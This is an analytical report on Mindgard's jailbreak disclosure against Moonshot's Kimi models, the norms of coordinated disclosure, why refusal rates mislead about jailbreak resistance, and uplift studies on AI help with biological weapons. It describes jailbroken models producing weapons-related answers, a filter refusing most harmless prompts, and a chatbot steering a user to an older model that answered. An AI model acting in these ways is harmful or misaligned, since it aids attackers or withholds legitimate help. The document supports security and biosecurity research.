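| September, day not reported | The BBC asks Moonshot for comment, and Moonshot contacts Mindgard |
| End of September | News outlets report Moonshot's internal review |

If the BBC called before Mindgard published on 12 September, Moonshot may already have been in touch with Mindgard, which would then have had a reason to hold the post back while they talked. If the BBC called afterwards, Mindgard published after nearly seven weeks of silence. A later call seems more likely, because the BBC's story appeared more than two weeks after the post.

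Nobody has explained Moonshot's silence. The company may have ignored the emails, or they may have gone to an inbox that nobody was reading in the weeks after a major launch. Neither bdnews24.com nor Wullman reports that Moonshot disputed Mindgard's account of the correspondence.

When Moonshot did respond, it was conciliatory about the testing. It told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny, and according to Wullman, it described such criticism as a central pillar of building better and safer AI. In its email to Mindgard, it also defended its models, citing their high refusal rate in internal tests.

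No outcome of the internal review was public by early December 2026. The press accounts don't describe its scope, so it could have been anything from a few engineers trying Mindgard's inputs to a full examination of how Moonshot trains its models to refuse.

Moonshot announced one safety measure in the meantime: it removed hacking-related data from K3.1 Pro's training. It said on 24 October that it did not want to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to the news site ChinaTechNews.com, which does not link the measure to Mindgard or the review. There is less sign of progress on biological weapons, since FAR.AI could still jailbreak K3.1 Pro into helping with requests about them.

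### What the two companies disagree about

Moonshot criticised Mindgard for making the weakness public, but Wullman does not give Moonshot's reasons. The company may have wanted more time, or it may have thought Mindgard should never publish such findings. A request for more time would be hard to take seriously, since Moonshot had not answered two messages. An objection to publishing at all would be hard to reconcile with welcoming outside scrutiny, unless Moonshot meant private scrutiny.

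Garraghan replied that Mindgard had told Moonshot on 27 July and had withheld key details of how the researchers bypassed the models' safeguards.

The press accounts don't establish what Mindgard's July email contained, so it is unclear how much Moonshot could do with the notice. Under Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a first report includes steps for reproducing the problem, a minimal demonstration and suggested remedies. If Moonshot received all that, it had 47 days to work on a fix. But some security firms first ask only for a contact. Pen Test Partners' *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, for example, rules out sending sensitive details until the two sides have agreed on a channel. If Mindgard's email was only a request for a contact, Moonshot knew for 47 days that a problem existed but could not have reproduced Mindgard's result.

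The second answer is stronger. Mindgard normally publishes enough technical guidance to reproduce a flaw. It was more careful with Kimi and withheld the method, so a reader of its post would still have to find a working jailbreak. That doesn't spare Moonshot embarrassment, but disclosure rules exist to protect people from attacks.

### How long do researchers usually wait?

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the developer about a flaw privately and allows a limited time for a fix before publishing. The deadline is a compromise between publishing at once, which could let attackers use the flaw before anyone had fixed it, and waiting indefinitely, which could let a company leave its customers unknowingly exposed for years.

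Ninety days is a common limit. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives developers 90 days and publishes at the deadline if there is no fix. If a fix comes sooner, the team waits 30 days before publishing so that users have time to install it. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* has the same terms. Ninety days from Mindgard's first email would have been 25 October, so Mindgard published 43 days early by this standard.

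Many researchers shorten the wait when a company doesn't answer, because they have no sign that anyone is working on a fix. modzero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019) normally allows 90 days but permits immediate publication if a company ignores several messages in the first 14 days. Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* gives a company that responds 120 days, but the programme may publish 15 business days after first contact if it has tried every reasonable way to reach the company and failed. The table applies these rules to Moonshot.

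| Policy | Wait if the company is silent | Date, counted from 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| modzero | 14 days | 10 August |
| Zero Day Initiative | 15 business days | 17 August |
| Mindgard | 30 days | 26 August |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | 25 October |

Mindgard's own rules are confusingly drafted. They begin with a 90-day deadline, but a later clause has the firm publishing 30 days after its first report. The clause that fits this case covers companies that don't respond. It gives a company seven days to acknowledge a report and lets Mindgard move towards publication if the company still hasn't answered after reasonable efforts over at least 30 days. Mindgard waited 17 days beyond that 30-day minimum.

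It is less clear that Mindgard made reasonable efforts to contact Moonshot. Mindgard defines these as at least three attempts by several methods, but bdnews24.com mentions only the email of 27 July and a follow-up a week later. The policy also allows the firm to bring in a third party such as CERT/CC, an American centre that passes reports between researchers and companies. That would have been sensible with a foreign company that wasn't answering email, but the press accounts don't mention it. Mindgard may have made attempts that the accounts omit. If it didn't, it followed its timetable without making all the contact attempts it was supposed to make in that time.

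A third attempt to reach Moonshot could have made a difference, since the BBC did get a response from the company in September. Pen Test Partners resends its first message after seven days, along with the planned publication date, and after 30 days tries again using every contact option. A message to Moonshot in late August naming 12 September as the publication date would have taken Mindgard very little effort and would have made Moonshot's later complaint much weaker.

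### The lesson Mindgard drew from Cursor

Mindgard had just been through a much longer dispute with Cursor over a flaw in its coding tool. Mindgard reported the flaw on 15 December 2025, the day it found it. It wrote to Cursor's security address, followed up, and asked publicly for a contact. Cursor's security chief eventually replied that an automated process had failed. HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting flaws, first closed the report as out of scope, then reopened it and reproduced the problem. Mindgard heard nothing after that. *Cursor 0day* disclosed the full details on 14 July, seven months after the report, with the flaw still unfixed, and advised users on how to protect themselves.

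According to Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, Cursor then responded publicly, arguing that customers are responsible for judging the code they open and that the report fell outside its definition of a security issue. Cursor also conceded that it should have told Mindgard this directly. Mindgard called the response unsatisfying but stressed that Cursor had responded only because of the publication.

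When Moonshot didn't answer in August, Mindgard had recent evidence from the Cursor case that waiting might achieve nothing and that publicity might at least get a reply. This probably made the firm more willing to publish, although nobody at Mindgard is on record as saying so. The Cursor case is also a reason not to read too much into silence, because Cursor's early silence came from a broken process and ended when Mindgard tried another route.

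Mindgard gave Cursor seven months before full disclosure, whereas it gave Moonshot less than seven weeks but kept the key part of the method private. Withholding that part makes the shorter wait easier to defend, since the usual reason for a long one is that publication will show attackers what to do.

### An email on the day of the release

Mindgard's first email reached Moonshot on the day Moonshot released K3's weights, which left little or no time to fix the model before release. Beijing is seven hours ahead of Britain in summer, so if Mindgard wrote from Britain at nine in the morning, the email arrived at four in the afternoon, perhaps after the weights were already online.

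Before releasing K3, Moonshot could have postponed the release and trained the model to resist this kind of jailbreak, and everyone who later downloaded it would have got the improved version. After the release, Moonshot could fix the hosted service and any new version of the files, but not the copies people already had. The same limit already applied to K2.6, which Moonshot had released in April.

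K3 Swarm is a hosted product, so Moonshot could still have used the 47 days to add a filter, change the agents' standing instructions or watch for accounts that behaved like Mindgard's.

If Bianchi's date is right, Mindgard knew about the problem for a week before it wrote to Moonshot. Moonshot had announced the release date on 16 July, so Mindgard could have sent a short warning on the 20th and the full report later. This seems to me the most serious criticism of how Mindgard handled the case, though it depends on a date with only one source. A week is a normal amount of time to check and write up a finding, but the release date made this one unusually urgent.

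An earlier warning might well have changed nothing. On 23 July two governments' testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published their finding that K3's safeguards had not prevented offensive hacking. Moonshot still went ahead with the release on schedule four days later, so an email from a start-up was unlikely to have delayed it.

### Do rules for software bugs fit a jailbreak?

The 90-day rule assumes a fault that a developer can find and correct. A programmer changes the faulty code, and the researcher confirms that the attack no longer works. Willis (2025), writing for Google Project Zero, observed that a flaw isn't fixed for users until they install the update. Moonshot can update its hosted service for all users, but someone who runs a downloaded copy of K2.6 has to choose to replace it, and a person who wants help with a weapon has good reason to keep the old one.

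A jailbreak also isn't caused by a single faulty line of code. Moonshot might be able to block Mindgard's exact input within days, but a reworded version might work the next day. Retraining the model to resist the whole approach would take far longer and might still fail. Ninety days can therefore be too little time for a real fix, even if it is more than Moonshot needs to add a filter.

Mindgard's policy makes some allowance for this. The firm accepts filters and stricter standing instructions as possible fixes, but may not treat a case as closed if a simple change of wording defeats them. It will also consider giving a company more time for retraining if the company protects users in the meantime with measures such as filters. Moonshot could have benefited from that provision only if it had replied.

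The cases also differ in who needs the warning. Cursor's users could protect themselves once they knew about the flaw. With a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the potential victims are members of the public who can't do anything with the information. Businesses that build products on Kimi, companies that host it and governments can act on it. They need to know that the safeguards fail and on which subjects, but they don't need the method, at least not in public. This supports announcing a jailbreak fairly soon and keeping the details private for much longer than 90 days, especially when the model's weights are already public.

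The possible route to running code on Moonshot's computers is a more ordinary security problem, and the usual disclosure rules apply well to it. Moonshot could fix any such weakness centrally, and until it did, a public report might direct attackers to it. Mindgard published this claim in the same post as the harmful answers, and the press accounts don't establish whether the weakness was still there on 12 September. Moonshot has a better case for objecting to the publication of this claim than to that of the jailbreak. But it had been silent for weeks, and its customers had an interest in knowing about a risk to a service they used.

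Google Project Zero has been trying an approach that would suit jailbreaks. Since July 2025, as Willis explained, the team has announced the company, the product, the report date and the 90-day deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, while keeping the technical details private. Mindgard could have posted a similar notice about Kimi in early August. Businesses using the models would have had more than a month's extra warning, and Moonshot would have had a public reason to answer its email. The notice might have encouraged a few people to try jailbreaking Kimi, but people try that with every new model.

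## Can a model refuse most harmful requests and still be easy to jailbreak?

Yes, so the "high refusal rate" that Moonshot cited in its reply to Mindgard doesn't answer the finding. A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests in a given test that a model declines, so it depends on which requests the testers chose. An attacker looks for one input that works and then reuses it. bdnews24.com quotes only the phrase "high refusal rate" and doesn't report a percentage or whether Moonshot's testers had tried any jailbreaks.

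### What a refusal rate leaves out

The industry consortium MLCommons has measured both how safely models respond to harmful requests and how well they resist jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first in plain words and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. Unsafe answers rose from 11 per cent to 19 per cent overall. On indiscriminate weapons, the category closest to Mindgard's main finding, they rose from 3.65 per cent to 17.85 per cent, and on violent crime from 1.56 per cent to 16.67 per cent.

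Weapons and violence had the lowest rates of unsafe answers to plain requests and the largest increases under attack. Developers train models hardest to refuse requests on these two subjects, so a jailbreak has the most refusals to remove there.

FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found a much wider gap in a single model from another Chinese company. DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every direct harmful request, but low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98 to 100 per cent of the time.

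A model can also have a high refusal rate because it refuses harmless requests. In an August audit, Agarwal gave K3 unsafe prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous. On Moonshot's hosted service, K3 refused 98 per cent of the unsafe prompts but also 70 per cent of the harmless ones. The downloaded weights, running elsewhere without Moonshot's filter, refused 86.5 per cent of the unsafe prompts and 4 per cent of the harmless ones. Some of the audit's tables are inconsistent, so these percentages may not be exact. Agarwal attributes most of the hosted service's refusals to the filter, which often returned an empty answer, including for 93 per cent of the questions in a multiple-choice biology test.

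If Moonshot measured its refusal rate on the hosted service, the result may reflect a blunt filter as much as the model. Mindgard may not have faced the same filter when it used K3 Swarm in July, since Moonshot could have added or tightened it later, or applied it differently to Swarm.

### How a 1 per cent failure rate adds up

Suppose a model refuses 99 per cent of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it refuses two in a row is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent. The chance that it refuses 100 in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The table gives the same calculation for other refusal rates.

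| Chance of refusing each attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A thousand attempts is not many for an attacker who automates them. Cutting the model's failure rate by a factor of ten might take a developer months, but the attacker would then need only about ten times as many tries.

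Real attempts are not independent, however, so the calculation can be wrong in either direction. A model that refuses 99 per cent of requests might have a 1 per cent chance of answering each one, or it might always answer one request in 100 and never answer the other 99. Both models would score the same in a test that tried each request once. But repeating a request in the same words would not help an attacker against the second model, which would still refuse 99 out of 100 requests even if the attacker tried each one 1,000 times.

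Actual models seem to fall between these extremes. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment that tried 400 harmful requests on a small Qwen model, 30,000 times each, with varied wording. The stricter of two automated graders classified 0.3 per cent of the 12 million answers as successful jailbreaks. If every try had had the same odds, each request would have succeeded about 90 times, but two never succeeded.

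The simple calculation is too optimistic about the defence because attackers can also learn from a refusal and change their approach, which gives the next attempt better odds. *aiXamine* (2026), which scores models out of 100 for resistance to jailbreaks, gave Gemini 3 about 95 against two sets of fixed attacks but only 20 against an attack that adapts to the model's answers. Claude 4.5, however, scored 96 against the same adaptive attack, and several Qwen3.5 models scored 98 or 99.

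A hosted service can make it harder to keep trying by banning an account after a run of suspicious requests, but this helps less once the attacker has found an input that works. Finding it may have taken 500 attempts, but the next harmful question may need only one. This matters especially for weapons, because a person planning something complicated would have dozens of questions and would get little use from a jailbreak that worked once by luck. Garraghan's description of how Kimi kept producing harmful ideas unprompted suggests that Mindgard had found a more reliable jailbreak.

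### Kimi's good scores on fixed tests

Moonshot's models appear to do well in two outside tests. In the MLCommons benchmark of eight models, K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreak prompts than to the plain ones. In Agarwal's audit on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful prompts with a standard scoring method, K3 scored 0.048, where lower is better, against 0.053 for GPT-4o and 0.203 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

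Maple and colleagues suggest that a model with K2.6's pattern of results may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused them, which would be real robustness. It may also have failed to understand the rewritten requests, or the automated grader may have failed to understand the answers. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The benchmark also sent one message at a time, never adjusted an attack after a refusal, and did not test agents, so it has little bearing on K3 Swarm.

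The results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro are a good reason not to rely on either test. It too gave fewer unsafe answers under attack in the MLCommons benchmark, and with a score of 0.032 it was the most resistant of the four models in Agarwal's audit. Yet FAR.AI's low-skill attackers defeated it nearly every time. A model can therefore score well on fixed tests and still be easy to jailbreak, so Kimi's scores are weak evidence against Mindgard's finding.

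### What would a useful robustness report contain?

Attack effort should come first, because almost any model will fail eventually and what matters in practice is how much work that takes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how to report it. In July, the team tested four leading models, none of them Kimi, on requests about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. They called a jailbreak "universal" if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one of these two areas, and estimated the cost of finding one by random search.

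Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they gave a minimum cost for those models instead. Skill made a large difference. Of 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 385 out of 500 when experts guided the choice. A report that gives the number of attempts but not who made them could therefore be badly misleading.

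A jailbreak's success rate depends on how researchers define success. Some count any answer that isn't an explicit refusal, while others require the answer to do what the attacker wanted. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the rates in earlier studies, partly because of these differences.

Results should also be reported separately for each topic, because a single overall figure can hide differences between them. When Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.5 with the earlier Grok 4.3, experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in the older model and none in the newer one. In the other four areas, the newer model was about as weak as the older one or weaker.

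Grading is the hardest part to get right. Testers usually have another AI model grade the answers, since no one can read millions of them, and the choice of grader can greatly change the result. In the Qwen experiment, one grader counted 4.4 per cent of the answers as successful jailbreaks, while the other counted 0.3 per cent of the same answers.

MLCommons checked its automated graders against human judgments. The graders marked 16 per cent of the unsafe answers as safe and 38 per cent of the safe answers as unsafe. The second error rate can't apply to the whole benchmark, because the graders would then have reported at least 38 per cent of all answers as unsafe, about twice what they did report. The answers that people checked were probably harder to grade than most. Still, the benchmark's absolute percentages are rough, as Maple and colleagues acknowledge.

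Even a consistent grader may not check whether an answer is true. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces the grading instructions for StrongREJECT. The grader must record whether the model refused, then score how convincing and how specific the answer was, giving the higher score when in doubt. It does not score correctness separately, so a fluent, detailed answer about a pathogen could get full marks even if it were wrong.

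*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), another developer's account of its own model, describes a better arrangement for biology. One grader decides whether the model refused, and a separate jury decides whether the answer was correct. On one test the developer also reports accuracy with refusals left out, so that a model that refuses often doesn't look ignorant. The comparison includes K2.6 and K3. For answers about weapons, specialists should check at least a sample by hand, because judging whether an answer would materially help someone do harm takes expertise. Nine human reviewers in the MLCommons project agreed less well on that question (0.63 on their measure of reliability) than on whether an answer was unsafe overall, where agreement was good (0.88).

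Finally, the report should state which version of the model the testers used, whether a filter was running, and how often the system refused harmless requests. Without that last figure, a developer could get an excellent result by blocking every request. Neither Moonshot's reply nor the press accounts of Mindgard's work come close to meeting this standard.

### What Moonshot has published about its own tests

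Moonshot AI's model card for K3 reports results on 45 benchmarks, covering coding, research, office work, vision and other areas. None of them measures refusals of harmful requests or resistance to jailbreaks.

The card counts refusals in one place, for Moonshot's competitors. One of Moonshot's in-house coding tests includes tasks related to security and safety, so the company discloses how often other models declined a task or fell back on an alternative. Claude Fable 5 did so on 14 of the 80 tasks and GPT-5.5 on three. This disclosure is fair to the competitors, since declining or falling back may have lowered their scores. But Moonshot gives no figure for K3, so a reader can't tell whether K3 refused none of the tasks or Moonshot left the number out.

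In the abstract of its K3 technical report, Moonshot AI describes "extensive evaluations" of coding, agentic work, knowledge, reasoning and vision. The abstract doesn't mention safety, though it may not list every evaluation.

The internal tests that Moonshot cited to Mindgard presumably exist. The company could easily make its claim meaningful, without helping attackers, by publishing the percentage, the topics, the version of the model and whether the testers had tried to get around the refusals.

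### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot said more about risk when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, but the risk it discussed was hacking. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) describes the announcement as mostly benchmark gains, with one unusually frank section on how Moonshot measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. The report on AsiaOne covers the removal of hacking-related training data but mentions no equivalent step for biology or chemistry.

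Such a step would have been relevant, because K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, according to Moonshot AI, and K3 already did well on biology. In Agarwal's audit, it answered 88.9 per cent of questions correctly on a test of biological knowledge that could be misused, slightly more than GPT-4o's 85.0 per cent. Removing data about hacking would do little to change that. Multiple-choice questions are a poor guide to whether a model could help make a weapon, but the score suggests that Moonshot had something to assess. Other developers publish such assessments. The Beam report, for instance, rates that model's effect on biological and chemical weapons risk separately, both as "Limited".

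In FAR.AI's test, published on 9 November, K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3 per cent of direct harmful requests and up to 99.4 per cent of those made using a jailbreak. By the calculation above, someone making only direct requests would need about 230 independent attempts for an even chance of at least one success, while someone using the jailbreak would nearly always succeed on the first attempt.

The 99.4 per cent figure comes from a different test on a different model from the two that Mindgard jailbroke, so it can't stand in for the success rate missing from the accounts of Mindgard's work. It is more useful as a check on Moonshot's defence. The model refused 99.7 per cent of direct requests, but that high refusal rate was almost no help in predicting how it would behave under attack.

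## Would such answers help someone make a biological or chemical weapon?

Such answers could help some people, but nobody seems to have measured how much the two jailbroken Kimi models would add to what a person can already find. The best evidence comes from two trials of other companies' models in 2025. Beginners with a chatbot did far better than those without one on biology tasks done at a computer, but they were no more likely to complete a difficult series of laboratory steps. Both trials were about biology, so they are weak evidence about chemical weapons.

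### Compared with what?

In an uplift study, two groups attempt the same task, but only one can use the AI model. If 10 per cent of people succeed without it and 15 per cent succeed with it, the model has added five percentage points, or multiplied the success rate by 1.5. Both figures are useful, because a model that raises the success rate from one in 10,000 to three in 10,000 has tripled it, yet nearly everyone still fails. But if the weapon could kill thousands, two extra successes would matter a great deal.

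The result depends on what help the other group has. Almost any chatbot would look useful compared with no help at all. Researchers usually give the other group internet access, because anyone planning an attack would have it, and the internet contains much of what is in textbooks. An expert friend would be much harder to outperform, since a friend can watch someone work, notice a mistake and answer the next question. A chatbot can do some of this, which is its main advantage over a search engine, and few people planning an attack have an expert they can ask.

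For a jailbroken Kimi, the comparison should also include other chatbots. Kimi adds nothing if a rival model gives the same answer freely, but a weaker model that answers may be the best help available if all the stronger ones refuse.

Most safety tests don't involve human users. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of test. Some measure what a model knows, often with multiple-choice questions, and others measure whether it can do useful research tasks, such as working out why an experiment failed. Refusal tests measure whether the model answers. Only uplift studies measure whether people do better with the model's help, and these are slow, expensive and ethically constrained.

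Developers therefore rely heavily on the cheaper tests. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, automatically graded questions made up around 40 per cent of the biological risk evaluations in Anthropic's model cards, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Such tests make it easy to compare models over time, but a high score doesn't establish that a person could put the model's knowledge to practical use.

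### What text can't supply

Someone with perfect instructions would still need the materials, many of which governments control. They would also need suitable equipment, a place to use it without harming themselves, practice, and a way to test the product, which is hard to do safely or in secret. Then they would have to turn it into a weapon. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert quoted in The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, considers this last step a major problem even for experienced people, and often a bigger one than making the virus.

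The physical work also leaves signs that investigators can notice. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) lists those they have traditionally watched for, including unusual purchases, movements of trained people and suspicious laboratory activity. A chatbot doesn't remove these signs, but it can move the early research into a private conversation, so the authorities might learn of a plot later than if the plotter had asked specialists.

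Biological and chemical weapons present different obstacles. A chemical agent doesn't reproduce, so the attacker has to make all of the poison the attack requires. A larger attack therefore needs more raw material, which gives suppliers and the police more chances to notice. A biological agent that reproduces can start from a very small sample, and a contagious one can spread far beyond the people first exposed, but the maker has to keep it alive and working, which takes a good deal of practice. The effects of a chemical attack are usually obvious within hours, while a biological attack may go unnoticed for days, and doctors may at first take it for a natural outbreak.

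The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to use both chemical and biological weapons. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, but its attempts at biological attacks caused no known deaths. The cult had money and trained scientists, so its failure with biological weapons suggests that biological attacks were harder to carry out than chemical ones, at least in the 1990s.

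Toxins such as ricin fall between biological and chemical weapons, because they come from living things but don't reproduce. Alexe cites an Indian assessment that counted more than 40 plots and incidents involving ricin since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, because the people involved generally made crude, very impure preparations. They already knew about ricin, so their main difficulty was evidently making it well.

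Specialists disagree about how much protection comes from the need for tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill people learn by doing or watching rather than reading. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this protection. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. The Norwegian case is a serious warning about what determined amateurs can do in chemistry, but it is weaker evidence about biology, where a beginner may follow every written step and still end up with dead cells.

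### Biology on a computer

The study that most supports the idea of large uplift is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). "In silico" means done on a computer, and "dual-use" describes knowledge that can be used for good or harm. The team recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each normally did one long task, with or without AI.

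The participants with AI could use several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They did better than those without AI on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The table gives the average scores on three of the sets, including the one where they did not.

| Test | Novices with internet only | Novices with AI | Experts with internet only |
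|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58% | 53% | no expert score |

Overall, Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it. This figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The novices without AI were right about 5 per cent of the time, which gives odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, which means being right about 18 per cent of the time. Accuracy therefore rose roughly three and a half times, which is a large effect, but the novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong.

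In the exception, Long-Form Virology, the team gave everyone the scientific paper that described the method they needed. Having AI then gave no measurable advantage, and Zhang and colleagues think this was because nobody had to search for the method. An accidental omission from the instructions and some refusals by the models complicate that result. But it illustrates how much the comparison matters, since the same models looked very powerful when compared with an internet search.

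On three of the four tests with expert scores, the novices with AI beat the experts. But the comparison favored the novices, who had ample time while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and a test score is a narrow measure of expertise. The models also often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so some novices evidently made the models' answers worse.

About 90 per cent of the participants with AI did not mention any difficulty with safeguards. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a serious failure of the safeguards. They may be partly right, but some questions came from general science tests, which a model has no reason to refuse, and participants who didn't mention a problem may still have had one.

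### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help with hands-on work of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

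The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless stand-in, and no one taught them the techniques. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Four people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was far from statistically significant, and one more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. The companies' safety filters were switched off for the trial, so the AI group had roughly the kind of access that a working jailbreak might give.

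People with AI did somewhat better at parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of those without it, and they got there about six days sooner on average. They also tended to get further through each task before giving up or running out of time. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

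The trial found no significant difference on its main measure, but too few participants succeeded to rule out a worthwhile benefit from the models. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

Records of what participants did help explain why so much computer-based ability did not translate into success in the lab. The models gave usable step-by-step help with growing cells, but in the DNA task they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to learn a movement by watching it. Yet growing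 cells was easier for beginners than the researchers had expected, which gives some support to Brent and McKelvey's doubts about tacit knowledge.

A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial left out. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did not have to hide anything. They also did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous process. In other respects, an attacker might have an easier time. The trial's beginners had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

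The trial is also old for AI research, since most of its models date from the first half of 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Developers have since become less confident of ruling out such help. Anthropic had already tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4, one of the models in both trials, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education make such weapons. Marshall and colleagues report that by July 2026 OpenAI was treating GPT-5.5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Anthropic was applying similar protections to Claude Opus 4.8, although it judged that the model did not reach its higher threshold, which concerns help for experts and new kinds of weapon.

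Experts may gain more than beginners. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better, and that experts in neighbouring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Neither trial tested this, because both gave AI only to novices.

### The transcripts shown to The New York Times

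In April 2026 The New York Times reported on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that biosecurity experts had shared with it. In the most frightening case, David Relman tested an unreleased chatbot. He said the company added some protections afterward, but he considered them insufficient. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supplied conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about spreading biological material, harming livestock and making a new toxin. Another scientist, who asked not to be named, got 8,000 words from a Google research tool about making a virus that had once caused a pandemic. He said the answer contained errors but could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions.

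The companies replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google said its biologists had found that the information in Esvelt's Gemini chats was public and harmless. It also said the chats came from an earlier model and that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions. OpenAI said one ChatGPT example did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said there was "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need to act.

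The argument that the information is already public is only partly convincing. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people with AI did much better than a control group that could use the whole public internet, so finding and assembling public information is evidently part of the work. But in the laboratory trial, AI did not measurably increase the number of people who finished. Sanderford's distinction therefore looks about right for beginners using the models of 2025, but it is less reassuring about people who already have laboratory skills.

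The point about older models is weaker still, because people can often still use them. When The New York Times asked a current version of Claude about a crop disease, the model refused to answer and suggested continuing with a previous version, which gave a detailed answer. Anthropic said this was intentional because older models were less likely to give harmful information.

The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven independent experts in virology and biosecurity, who were also divided. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Kuhn thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared a virus to a Swiss watch and doubted that an amateur could take apart and reassemble one, but he too was concerned about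 experienced people using AI.

Experts like Esvelt know what to ask and can recognise a good answer, so a beginner might not have the same conversation with the same model. The experts also chose which transcripts to share, so readers can't tell how often the models gave poor answers or refused.

A criminal case in India gives a little evidence of what happens outside such tests. In 2025 police in Gujarat arrested a doctor and accused him of trying to extract ricin for an Islamic State attack. A lead investigator told The New York Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. According to Alexe, the doctor had not isolated the toxin when police stopped him. OpenAI said that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information already available online. If the allegations are true, a would-be attacker did consult a chatbot, but the case doesn't show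 whether it got him any further than a search engine would have.

### What Anthropic found on its own service

In September 2026, the same month as Mindgard's blog post, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believed no private company had published such evidence from its own platform before. It banned the accounts and withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries.

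The amount of help Claude gave varied considerably between cases. In one, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, by a military research institute, would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more harmful. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. The filters restricted this person to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company estimated that the help was limited, mostly clerical assistance with data and study planning.

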